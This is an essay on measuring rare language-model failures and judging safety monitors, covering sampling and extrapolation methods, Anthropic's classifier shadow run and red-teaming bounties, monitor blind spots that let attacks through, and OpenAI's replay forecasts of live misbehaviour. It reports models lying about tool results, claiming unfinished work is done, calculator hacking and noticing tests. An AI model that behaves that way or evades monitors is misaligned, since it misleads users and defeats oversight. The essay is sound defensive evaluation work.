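Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software developers could often justify such strong beliefs. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, an observer who knew nothing about the method beforehand should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the new system still has an 8% chance of falling short. This estimate also holds only if the old systems resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar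 two programs are. The problem is probably worse for language models, since further training can change their behaviour unintentionally.

Others have been more hopeful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes systems whose structure leads to a simple formula for the assessor's confidence. The best-known version pairs a complex component with one so simple that it may have no faults. If the complex one fails in 1 case in 10,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simple one has any fault, the chance that both fail together is at most 1 in 10 million. The simple component might be a few lines of code that refuse every bank transfer above a fixed sum,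 but it could hardly be a neural network.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini stood by their basic message but complained that people had read a fixed numerical limit into it. How much a test can show depends on the system and the other evidence available. It seems fairest to apply the same reading to AI, so that a team can claim a failure rate bound lower than 3/n if it can say where the extra confidence comes from and how much that source adds.

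### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A team can also try to estimate how often a failure would occur without waiting for it to happen. Most responses to a risky request may be safe while a few are not. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict the behaviour of a model over many more requests than they test. Their method works as follows:

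1. Collect a sample of requests like those the model will receive.
2. For each request, estimate the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. One way is to ask the model the same thing many times.
3. Take the ten requests with the highest chances and convert each chance p to a score, −ln(−ln p).
4. Fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of requests that are at least as risky.
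5. Extend the line to rarer, riskier requests than any in the sample.

On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the requests become ten times rarer. In the invented example below, it falls from 9.2 to 6.9 between the two measured rows, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 5.2 and 3.9, which determine the last two rows.

| Share of requests at least this risky | Chance of a dangerous answer | Basis |
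|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | Extrapolated |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Extrapolated |

From 1,000 requests, the team would predict that the worst request in 100,000 produces a dangerous answer about 2% of the time. This prediction is sensitive to the slope. It would be 5.4% if the factor were 0.65, and 0.7% if it were 0.85.

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried this on several Claude models with requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Their predictions of the worst request's risk were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted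 a curve to all the requests. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a run without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, 3/n, and no estimate of the rate itself.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which a developer can calculate directly. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and looked for a key word, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest risk would exceed one half. The largest predictions covered about a thousand times as many requests as the sample, so predicting from thousands of requests to billions remains untested. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the sample, which is false when attackers change their approach after each refusal.

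### Making the failure common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling first makes the rare event more frequent on purpose. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 1 time in 10,000, and an altered version does so half the time. The team collects 500 answers from the altered version, and 250 are dangerous. It then weights each dangerous answer by the probability that the real model gives that exact answer, divided by the probability that the altered one does. If every weight is 1/5,000, the estimate is 250 × 1/5,000 ÷ 500, which is 1 in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 500 answers from the real model would probably have contained no dangerous ones.

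In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) altered the inputs instead of the model. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular word fragment the top prediction of very small language models with one, two or four layers. The true rates, which they measured with over 4 billion inputs per model and input type, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The estimation methods could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

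Importance sampling gave the best estimates. A method that fits a statistical description to the model's internal activity and extrapolates from it did less well, but still beat ordinary sampling. However, the inputs were strings of independently chosen fragments of text, and the event was a single fragment of output, so the result is weak evidence about harmful conversations. Importance sampling also has to find some inputs that cause the failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest events it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. The team then still doesn't know how much a run without failures proves.

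Parulekar and Liu also found that Wu and Hilton's method based on internal activity tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Their own method was usually more accurate, but Wu and Hilton's scored better when they penalised underestimates heavily. For a catastrophic failure, a team may prefer an estimate that is too high to one that is too low.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They kept the question fixed and altered the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity that makes it less likely to refuse. To keep the altered model close enough to the original, they could weaken this change, mix the two models' predictions, or switch back to the original after the first few words. They used an automated search to find the settings that gave the steadiest estimates.

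On five small open models, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000. The experiments also show that testing one answer per question can greatly understate the risk. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when asked each one once, in its most predictable mode. When asked each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

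Small changes of wording mattered even more. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated risk of a harmful answer of 5 in a trillion when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. When asked for ways to "belittle" someone based on their gender, its risk was 1.5 in 1,000. Nobody could check the first figure by ordinary sampling, so its exact value is doubtful, but sampling did confirm that the wordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. An estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about the risk of another.

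Angell and colleagues also predicted the worst risk among new wordings from a sample of others. But they split the wordings at random, so versions of the same question probably appeared in both groups, which would make prediction easier than it is for new questions. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, which a company renting someone else's model doesn't have. It also depends on an automated judge of harm that can be wrong, and the experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason before replying.

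*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events in stages, without internal access to the model. If 1 in 10 prompts leads to a long answer, 1 in 10 of those to a very long one, and 1 in 10 of those to an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is 1 in 1,000. At each stage, the method makes small changes to the prompts that produced the longest answers so far and keeps the changed prompts whose answers are still above the current length threshold. With as few as 200 evaluations, it could estimate the probability of excessively long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

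The prompts are artificial strings of word fragments, though, chosen so that each has a known probability, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use. A team could use such results to compare a candidate with the current version on the same prompts, but not to estimate the number of failures per day.

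## Judging a new safety monitor from its silent verdicts

A candidate safety monitor's shadow log lists the exchanges it flagged. Its most serious failures are the harmful exchanges it didn't flag, and the log doesn't distinguish these from harmless conversations. A team therefore has to combine the log with other evidence, as Anthropic did for the weapons monitor it ran in shadow in December 2025.

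### Anthropic's shadow run

Cunningham and colleagues built this monitor in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the internal activity Claude produces anyway while writing an answer. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a language model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system bases its verdict on a weighted average of the two scores. Frequent false alarms from the probe are acceptable because it only passes exchanges on to the second stage and never blocks them itself.

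During the run, the probe escalated about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of queries. The language model therefore cleared roughly 109 of every 110 exchanges it read. The system needed about an eighth as much computing as an earlier two-stage version without a probe, and about a fortieth as much as a single classifier that read everything. In its public announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

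The probe uses very little compute, so the total depends mostly on how much real traffic is escalated to the language model, and doubling the escalation rate would roughly double it. That rate can't be estimated from a test set unless the test set closely resembles what users send.

Participants in the separate red-teaming exercise made 198,000 attempts and could earn up to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Participants found only one, which took 30 hours. Nobody got all eight answers at that level of detail.

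Red-teamers had found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on an older system. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably harder to break, but a single finding is weak evidence of how much harder. Anthropic had also changed the reward rules and replaced four of the eight questions between campaigns. Results also depend on who attacks. For the two-stage version without a probe, experts outside the reward programme found attacks that worked across all the questions, which the programme's participants had not done.

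### Why there are two figures for older systems

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with two figures for earlier monitors of the same general design, 0.38% in one place and 0.073% in another. Those two figures come from different measurements.

| Monitor | Share of traffic | How Anthropic measured it |
|---|---|---|
| First published version | 0.38% more refusals than without it | 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations |
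| Anthropic's later version of that design | 0.073% | First week of live use |
| Single classifier reading questions and answers together | 0.038% | First week of live use |
| Two stages, no probe | 0.036% | First week of live use |
| Two stages with probe | 0.050% | A month in shadow |

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers*, using an older model and a monitor for chemical weapons only. Claude refuses some requests without any monitor, so they counted only the increase in refusals. In 5,000 conversations, 0.38% is 19 extra refusals, so by chance alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.6%. They also counted conversations, whereas Cunningham and colleagues counted queries. A conversation usually contains several queries, any of which can be flagged.

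Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% drop, calculated from the larger figure. Compared with 0.073%, the drop is about 32%, and the new system flags more traffic than the two versions just before it. The 0.073% is the fairer comparison because Anthropic measured its own system on live traffic, although the periods and the models still differed.

### What a flag rate leaves out

In the same announcement, Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all queries. The share of harmless queries that a monitor flags is its false-positive rate, and calculating it requires someone to decide which flagged queries were harmless.

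The mix-up makes little practical difference here, because any monitor that does better than chance has a false-positive rate no higher than its flag rate.

The confusion matters more in reports of improvement. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut biology-related "fallbacks" by about 85% in testing. In a fallback, the system switches a user of Claude Fable 5 to a less capable model after a biology question. Anthropic presents the change as a large reduction in false positives, which is plausible, since most biology questions are harmless. But raising the threshold until the classifier missed most dangerous questions would also reduce fallbacks, so readers need to know the classifier's recall to interpret the 85% figure.

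Suppose a candidate monitor screens 1 million exchanges and flags 500, the same rate as Anthropic's monitor. Reviewers read all 500 and judge 60 harmful, which makes precision 12%. The other 440 are false alarms, so the false-positive rate is about 0.044%.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) calls auditing precision "qualitatively difficult but statistically simple". If a monitor flags 500 of a million exchanges, reviewers may disagree about whether a question on pesticides is harmful, but they know which 500 exchanges to read. To measure recall, they also have to search the other 999,500 for harmful exchanges the monitor missed.

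Overall accuracy won't help in judging a monitor when the cases it should flag are rare. Wei and colleagues built a crude filter that removed news-site comments containing any of ten words. It classified nearly 95% of 1.7 million comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. About 94% of the comments were harmless, so a filter that removed nothing would have scored almost as well. In the example above, a monitor that never flags anything could easily be more than 99.9% accurate.

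### Auditing unflagged traffic

Reviewers can estimate the misses directly by reading a random sample of unflagged exchanges. Suppose they read 3,000 and find nothing harmful. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.1% of unflagged exchanges could still be harmful, which is about 1,000 misses. The monitor caught 60, so its recall could be as low as 60 out of 1,060, or about 6%.

To show that recall is above 50%, the team has to rule out 60 or more misses among 999,500 exchanges. To do that, it has to audit about 50,000 of them and find none harmful.

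| Unflagged exchanges read, none harmful | Misses still possible | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 300 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 60 | 50% |
| 200,000 | 15 | 80% |

At a minute each, 50,000 exchanges would take one full-time reviewer about 21 weeks. Even then, a good monitor could easily fail the test. If its true recall is 80%, it has missed 15 exchanges, and an audit of 50,000 has a 54% chance of finding at least one. If the audit finds exactly one, the 95% upper limit is about 94 misses, so the team could claim only that recall is at least 39%.

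These numbers are discouraging because harmful exchanges are rare. A small random audit is still worth doing because it can reveal a very poor monitor. If the candidate had missed 5,000 harmful exchanges, reviewers reading 3,000 randomly chosen exchanges would almost certainly have found some of them.

### Looking harder near the threshold

Most monitors give each exchange a score and flag those above a threshold. Misses are likely to be more common just below the threshold than among exchanges with very low scores, so reviewers can read more of the former. They then have to correct for having done so. If exchange i had a probability πᵢ of being in the audit, and yᵢ is 1 if reviewers judge it harmful and 0 if not, the estimated number of misses is

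Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the audited exchanges. An exchange with a 1 in 5 chance of selection counts as five when it turns up. It turns up a fifth of the time, so on average it counts once, which is why the estimate isn't biased by the uneven sampling. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

In the example, the team might read 2,000 of the 10,000 unflagged exchanges nearest the threshold and 1,000 of the remaining 989,500. If reviewers find 8 harmful exchanges near the threshold and none elsewhere, the team would estimate 8 × 5 = 40 misses and a recall of about 60%. A purely random audit of 3,000 unflagged exchanges would probably have found none of those 40.

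But the team has now read only 1,000 exchanges from the low-scoring group, so by the 3/n rule that group could contain nearly 3,000 misses. If the team assumes nothing about the group, recall could be as low as 2%, a weaker lower bound than the random audit gave. The estimate of 60% is trustworthy only if the monitor gives harmful exchanges fairly high scores even when it misses them. An attack in an unfamiliar form might get a very low score, and reviewers would then have little chance of finding it. Choosing the audit sample with a different classifier's scores helps, because that classifier may miss different kinds of attacks.

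Pinterest has used weighted sampling every day for over a year to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by its risk score plus a small constant. The constant keeps a risk score of zero from excluding an item, since no correction can account for items that had no chance of selection.

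Pinterest's dashboards also show an effective sample size, which is the size of an evenly weighted sample that would be about as informative. If each audited item has weight aᵢ, the effective sample size is (Σaᵢ)² / Σaᵢ². In the example, 2,000 exchanges have a weight of 5 and 1,000 have a weight of about 990, so for detecting misses of any kind anywhere in the traffic, the 3,000 audits are only as informative as about 1,020 random ones. In simulations, Dobi and colleagues found that precision fell sharply when selection depended too steeply on risk scores, so they advise using the weakest dependence that finds enough violations.

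Wei and colleagues recommend using early results to guide the sampling. A classifier sorts the unflagged items into equal-sized groups by score, and people judge a small pilot sample from each. The team then takes most of its remaining sample from the groups where the pilot judgements varied most. In their test on news comments, the best version needed up to half as many judgements as random sampling. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, since people make the final decisions.

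They were estimating how many toxic comments the filter had missed, and those made up 4.1% of what remained. With 60 misses in a million exchanges, the rate would be nearly 700 times lower, and most pilot samples would contain nothing harmful to learn from. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) handles cases as rare as one in a million by updating the sampling after each batch of judgements. On a fixed budget, this method gave more accurate estimates on average than earlier ones. But it starts with a statistical model of which items are likely to be positive, so it works best when the team already has some idea of what its monitor misses.

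### Using a language model as the auditor

A language model could read all 999,500 unflagged exchanges. Pinterest used one to judge samples, which was about 15 times faster than human review and cost more than 90% less. But when harms are rare, even a very low false-positive rate can produce more false reports than true ones.

Suppose 60 of the unflagged exchanges are harmful, and the auditing model correctly reports 90% of harmful exchanges but wrongly reports 0.1% of harmless ones. It will report about 1,053 exchanges, of which only 54 are harmful. A team that counted every reported exchange as harmful would estimate its monitor's recall at about 5%, when the true figure is 50%.

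If the team knows the auditor's recall r and false-positive rate f, it can correct the measured rate with a formula that Dobi and colleagues use when false positives become too large to ignore:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

With the correct values, this recovers the 60 misses. But if the team puts f at 0.105% instead of 0.1%, it estimates 4 misses, and if it puts f at 0.095%, it estimates 116. Few teams could measure a false-positive rate that precisely.

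It's safer to have people read the 1,053 reports. That removes the false positives, leaving 54 confirmed misses and an unknown number that the auditing model overlooked. Reading about a thousand exchanges takes a few days, while a random audit would take months and reveal less. The result still depends on the auditing model's recall, so the team now has the original problem with a second system. This helps if the second system is clearly better than the first.

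An auditor can often be more powerful than the monitor it checks, because it doesn't have to keep up with a live conversation. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes using slower, more powerful monitors on stored traffic to assess how often people get past the company's live classifiers and how often those classifiers flag innocent messages. The same auditor can check a candidate monitor's shadow log. But if Anthropic trained the auditor and the candidate on similar data, they would probably share some blind spots.

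### Comparing the candidate with the current monitor

A team deciding whether to replace a monitor needs to know if the candidate catches more than the current version. It can find that out by reviewing only the cases that either monitor flagged, without knowing the candidate's recall.

Medical researchers do this when they compare screening tests. The definitive test may be invasive or expensive, so doctors usually give it only to people who screen positive. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) explains that such a trial can show the ratio between the shares of all cases that the two tests find, but not the shares themselves.

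Suppose the current monitor read the same million exchanges without blocking any, and reviewers judged every exchange that either monitor flagged.

| Harmful exchanges | Candidate flagged | Candidate did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Current version flagged | 40 | 10 |
| Current version did not flag | 20 | Unknown |

The candidate caught 60 harmful exchanges and the current version caught 50. The candidate's recall was therefore 1.2 times as high, however many harmful exchanges there were, because both recalls are divided by the same total. If the total were 75, the recalls would be 80% and 67%. If it were 1,000, they would be 6% and 5%, and both monitors would be bad.

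The evidence for a difference comes from the 30 exchanges that only one monitor caught. If the monitors were equally good, a split of 20 to 10 or more uneven would still occur about one time in ten, so the candidate's lead might be luck. A longer run would help show whether it is. If reviewers are short of time, they can read only the disagreements, since the 40 joint catches add equally to both totals.

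Someone should take particular care in reading the 10 exchanges that only the current version caught. If they have little in common, the candidate may have made a few unrelated mistakes. If all 10 involve the same kind of weapon, the candidate has lost an ability, even though its total is better. In that case, running both monitors might be better than replacing the current one.

### Inserting known harmful cases

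A team can also measure the candidate's recall by planting known harmful exchanges in its copy of the traffic, as it would to test its reviewers. If the candidate flags 180 of 200 planted exchanges, its recall on those cases is 90%, with a margin of error of about four or five percentage points. A random audit would need hundreds of thousands of judgements to estimate recall as precisely.

Recall measured on inserted cases is only as representative as the cases themselves. Suppose 90% of them resemble attacks the team has seen before and 10% are of a newer kind. A candidate that catches 95% of the familiar kind and 20% of the newer kind will have a measured recall of 87.5%. If real attacks are split evenly between the two kinds, its recall on them will be 57.5%. The team can report recall for each kind separately, so that readers can at least apply their own guess about the mixture.

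Recall looks too high when it is measured on cases that the developers used for training. In one test of their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers and excluded any red-teamer whose exchanges had been used in training. This is stricter than holding back a random selection of exchanges, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other.

Bug bounty programmes supply more realistic cases. Anthropic says in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it will run its monitoring classifiers on traffic from its own programme to see how well they identify people who get past the live defences. These are real people looking for weaknesses, and the programme records when they succeed. But the results apply to the exact version they attacked. Anthropic warns that one large set of its results came from earlier classifiers, and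 that the ones it deployed were smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to get past.

Incidents that a team discovered by other means can also serve as known cases. In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests and training, for incidents involving internet access. A simple scan for signs such as web addresses selected 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about. This is reassuring, but with only four cases, the 95% lower limit on recall is 47%. The people who designed the search also knew what those four incidents looked like.

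Inserted cases should go through the same system as ordinary traffic, because a classifier can work correctly while the system around it fails. In the red-teaming that Sharma and colleagues organised, the classifier flagged the harmful answers to one participant's questions, but a software error let up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) reach the participant after the flag. As a result, the participant appeared to have found an attack that worked on every question.

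The team can check the inserted cases against its other results. If recall really is 90%, the candidate caught 60 of about 67 harmful exchanges and missed about 7. A random audit of 3,000 would then have only a 2% chance of finding any of those 7. If the audit does find one, the inserted cases were probably easier to catch than the real ones.

### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, tagging and releasing them, and then catching a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have tags, the first batch was probably about a fifth of the population. Two monitors can play the parts of the two catches. If they find n₁ and n₂ harmful exchanges, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

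N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

With the numbers above, the candidate caught 40 of the 50 exchanges the current version found, so it probably caught about 80% of the rest too. If its 60 catches are 80% of the total, the total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. The two monitors found 70 between them, so about 5 escaped both.

The method is attractive because it needs no further reviewing. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) uses it to estimate how many relevant papers two researchers have missed in a literature search. Software engineers have long applied it to the defects that different inspectors find. But *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) notes that nobody knew the true number of defects in an influential early application to 13 reviews of planned software features. The engineers therefore couldn't check the estimate.

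The formula assumes that every item is equally likely to be caught, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) states, and that the two searches are independent. Monitors usually violate both assumptions. If there were 400 more harmful exchanges in a form that neither monitor could detect, the counts of 60, 50 and 40 and the estimate of 75 would stay the same, but the true total would be 475 and the candidate's recall would be 13%. When the same cases are easy for both monitors to detect, the overlap leads the formula to overestimate the recall of both.

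The formula can also give a total that is far too high. This happens if one monitor specialises in chemistry and the other in biology, because they will rarely catch the same exchange. Comparing them separately on each subject would help.

A team using the method should choose two monitors that work as differently as possible. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores on attack attempts agreed less with a separate language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other. But the probe was trained on judgements from another classifier of the same family, so it may miss some of the attacks that classifier misses. It's therefore usually safest to treat an overlap estimate of recall as optimistic, which makes a low estimate a good reason to worry.

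The counts must include only exchanges that reviewers have confirmed as harmful. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* shows that if one list is complete and correct but the other contains false items, the estimate is too high by a factor of one divided by the second list's precision. With a precision of 12%, it would be more than eight times too high.

### When the current monitor already blocks

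All these methods are harder to use when a live monitor removes part of the traffic. This probably affected Anthropic's shadow run. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* says the model launched with classifiers that look for dangerous inputs and outputs, and its *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* explains why they might have blocked a user's message. Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether their 0.05% includes exchanges that the live classifiers had blocked.

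Suppose users attempt 100 harmful exchanges, and the current monitor blocks 70. The candidate's log contains only the 30 that got through, so two candidates that would judge the other 70 very differently can have identical logs.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Caught, of the 30 that got through | 12 | 12 |
| Would have caught, of the 70 blocked | 66 | 20 |
| Recall in the filtered log | 40% | 40% |
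| Recall on all traffic | 78% | 32% |

Candidates A and B look the same in the filtered log. A looks mediocre there because the log includes only cases that were too hard for the current version. Replacing the current monitor with B would be a serious step backwards, because it would let through 50 exchanges that are blocked today.

Filtering also makes the measured flag rate too low. The current monitor removes harmless exchanges that look suspicious, and the candidate would have flagged some of those as well. If the current monitor blocks 700 exchanges in a million and the candidate would have flagged 300 of them, a candidate with 500 logged flags would have raised 800 without the filtering. A team that allows at most 600 flags would then approve a candidate that disturbs more people than the team intended.

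The team can fix this by having the candidate score blocked exchanges too. If the current version blocked the request, the team can give the candidate the same request. If it stopped the answer partway through, the log contains only part of what the candidate would have read. The team knows the candidate would have caught the exchange if it flags that part, but if it doesn't, it might still have flagged the answer a few sentences later.

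The team can then report recall as a range. Suppose the candidate flags 50 of the 70 blocked exchanges from the partial text, leaving 20 undecided, and catches 12 of the 30 that got through. Its recall is between 62% and 82%. The team could narrow this range by letting the model finish the blocked answers in an isolated system, but it would then be producing and storing the instructions the monitor is meant to prevent. When those instructions are for weapons, it may be better to accept the wider range.

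Anthropic suggests that blocked users with legitimate requests rephrase them or switch to Claude Sonnet 4, which had different safeguards. Rephrasing a request five times creates six similar log entries, and switching models keeps a user's later requests out of the log. Counting people or conversations as well as exchanges keeps a few persistent users from dominating the results, but it doesn't help with attackers who will adapt to the new monitor once it starts blocking.

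Traffic without any filter would avoid these distortions, but it's rare and may be unrepresentative. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports one accidental example. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message they had sent, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate red-teaming. Most of the flags therefore came from testing, so their total would be a poor measure of real misuse.

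The internal setting that turned off the blocking had also turned off the logging, so nobody could review the flagged exchanges until Anthropic went back to the raw transcripts.

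## Judging a new model by replaying real conversations

Reviewers can check the verdicts in a monitor's shadow log one at a time. A candidate chat model's log contains answers instead, and the team mainly wants to know how often the model will give bad ones once millions of people use it. OpenAI estimates this with a replay method called Deployment Simulation, which Williams and colleagues tested on several releases of the models behind ChatGPT.

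Ordinary safety tests are poorly suited to estimating how often a model fails in normal use. They usually consist of prompts chosen because they are likely to cause trouble, so models fail on them far more often. They also can't be designed for kinds of trouble nobody has thought of, and models often detect that they are being tested. A random sample of real user requests avoids most of these problems.

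### The five steps

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current version. Keep each conversation up to and including that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have the candidate write the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to the live service.
3. Run an automated audit that searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
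4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix a grader for each one, meaning a set of instructions with which a language model labels answers. The share of answers that the grader labels as misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the candidate's live traffic and compare.

The candidate writes only one answer per conversation because the recorded user never replied to that answer. To continue, the team would need another model to invent the user's next message. OpenAI tests long exchanges separately, using simulated users who steer conversations about subjects such as self-harm over many turns while a grader checks every answer (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). Those users are deliberately difficult, so the results don't measure how often bad answers occur in normal use.

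In a forum post, Williams and colleagues call for safety tests to be "forecasts with post-release scorecards", and the fifth step provides the scorecard. However, this comparison only tests how well the team predicted the grader's count. If a grader misses some kind of misbehaviour, it will miss it in both the replay and the live traffic, and the forecast can still look excellent. Someone therefore still has to check the grader against human judgement.

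### How close the forecasts came

The study used 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four are versions that reason before they reply. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading in 20 categories. Eleven cover content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine cover behavior such as inventing web search results or claiming that unfinished work is done.

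GPT-5 was the starting point, which left 20 forecasts for each of three later models. Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They measured errors as factors, so forecasts of twice and half the live rate are both wrong by a factor of 2. According to OpenAI, the median error was a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

Forecasts and live rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some categories are a hundred times more common than others. Anyone who knew that invented facts are common and extremist propaganda is rare could get a fairly high correlation without knowing anything about the new model.

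A team preparing a release cares more about how these rates change. The replay was compared with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already used in launch decisions. Nine categories of disallowed content across three releases gave 27 cases. In 13 of them, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes, and Challenging Prompts predicted 7.

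Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism. No model had failed any of its extremism prompts, so it predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. It is fair to count these as misses, because a test that no model fails can't detect change, but all three come from the same defect. Without extremism, the replay would be right in 9 of 10 comparisons and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 comparisons with smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, about what guessing would achieve.

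Before a release, the team knows only which rates the replay predicts will change by a factor of 1.5 or more. Going by the rates that Williams and colleagues publish, 12 of the 27 predictions were for changes that large. The live rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of the 12, but by a factor of 1.5 or more in only 7. One of the other two predictions would have falsely reassured the team. The replay predicted that GPT-5.2 would help with violent crime less than half as often as GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 helped about a quarter more often.

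### The forecast that nothing would change

For GPT-5.4, the researchers filed three hypotheses in advance. One was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear above a certain rate, and the audit of live traffic found none. The other two were that the replay would beat forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, and that it would beat the simplest forecast, which assumes every rate stays the same as with GPT-5.2.

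They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the live count. If the live rate is q and the forecast is p, and both are small, the penalty for a wrong forecast is approximately

q ln(q/p) − q + p

This is zero when p equals q. The table applies the formula to five of the 20 categories. Rates and penalties are both in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Category | Live rate | Replay forecast | No-change forecast | Replay penalty | No-change penalty |
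|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | 0.2 | 97.5 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | 104.6 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 73.2 | 16.7 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2. The replay predicted this almost exactly, and a team relying on old rates would have missed the increase. But the replay's predictions for fabricated facts and calculator hacking were so far off that its total penalty over all 20 categories was about 65 higher than the no-change forecast's. The results did not support the hypothesis that the replay would beat that forecast (p = 0.66).

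This score gives most weight to common misbehaviour. The replay's extremism forecast was 3.5 times too low, but the replay lost under 3 points for it because extremism is rare. A team that worries mostly about rare and serious failures could reasonably choose a different score, as long as it chooses before seeing the results.

The replay beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute the losses partly to a fixed bias in the replay, which matters most when the true change is small. If the bias affects the current and new models equally, a team can remove much of it by also replaying the same conversations with the current model and comparing the two replays. OpenAI did this in later releases.

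The hypothesis about Challenging Prompts has a more complicated history. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if neither forecast were better. In that case, the 512 possible patterns of wins and losses across nine categories would be equally likely. In the final analysis, 24 of them favour the replay at least as strongly as the actual result, so p = 24/512, or about 0.047.

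| Forecasts | p against no change | p against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filed on 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Filed on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections made once the outcomes were known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

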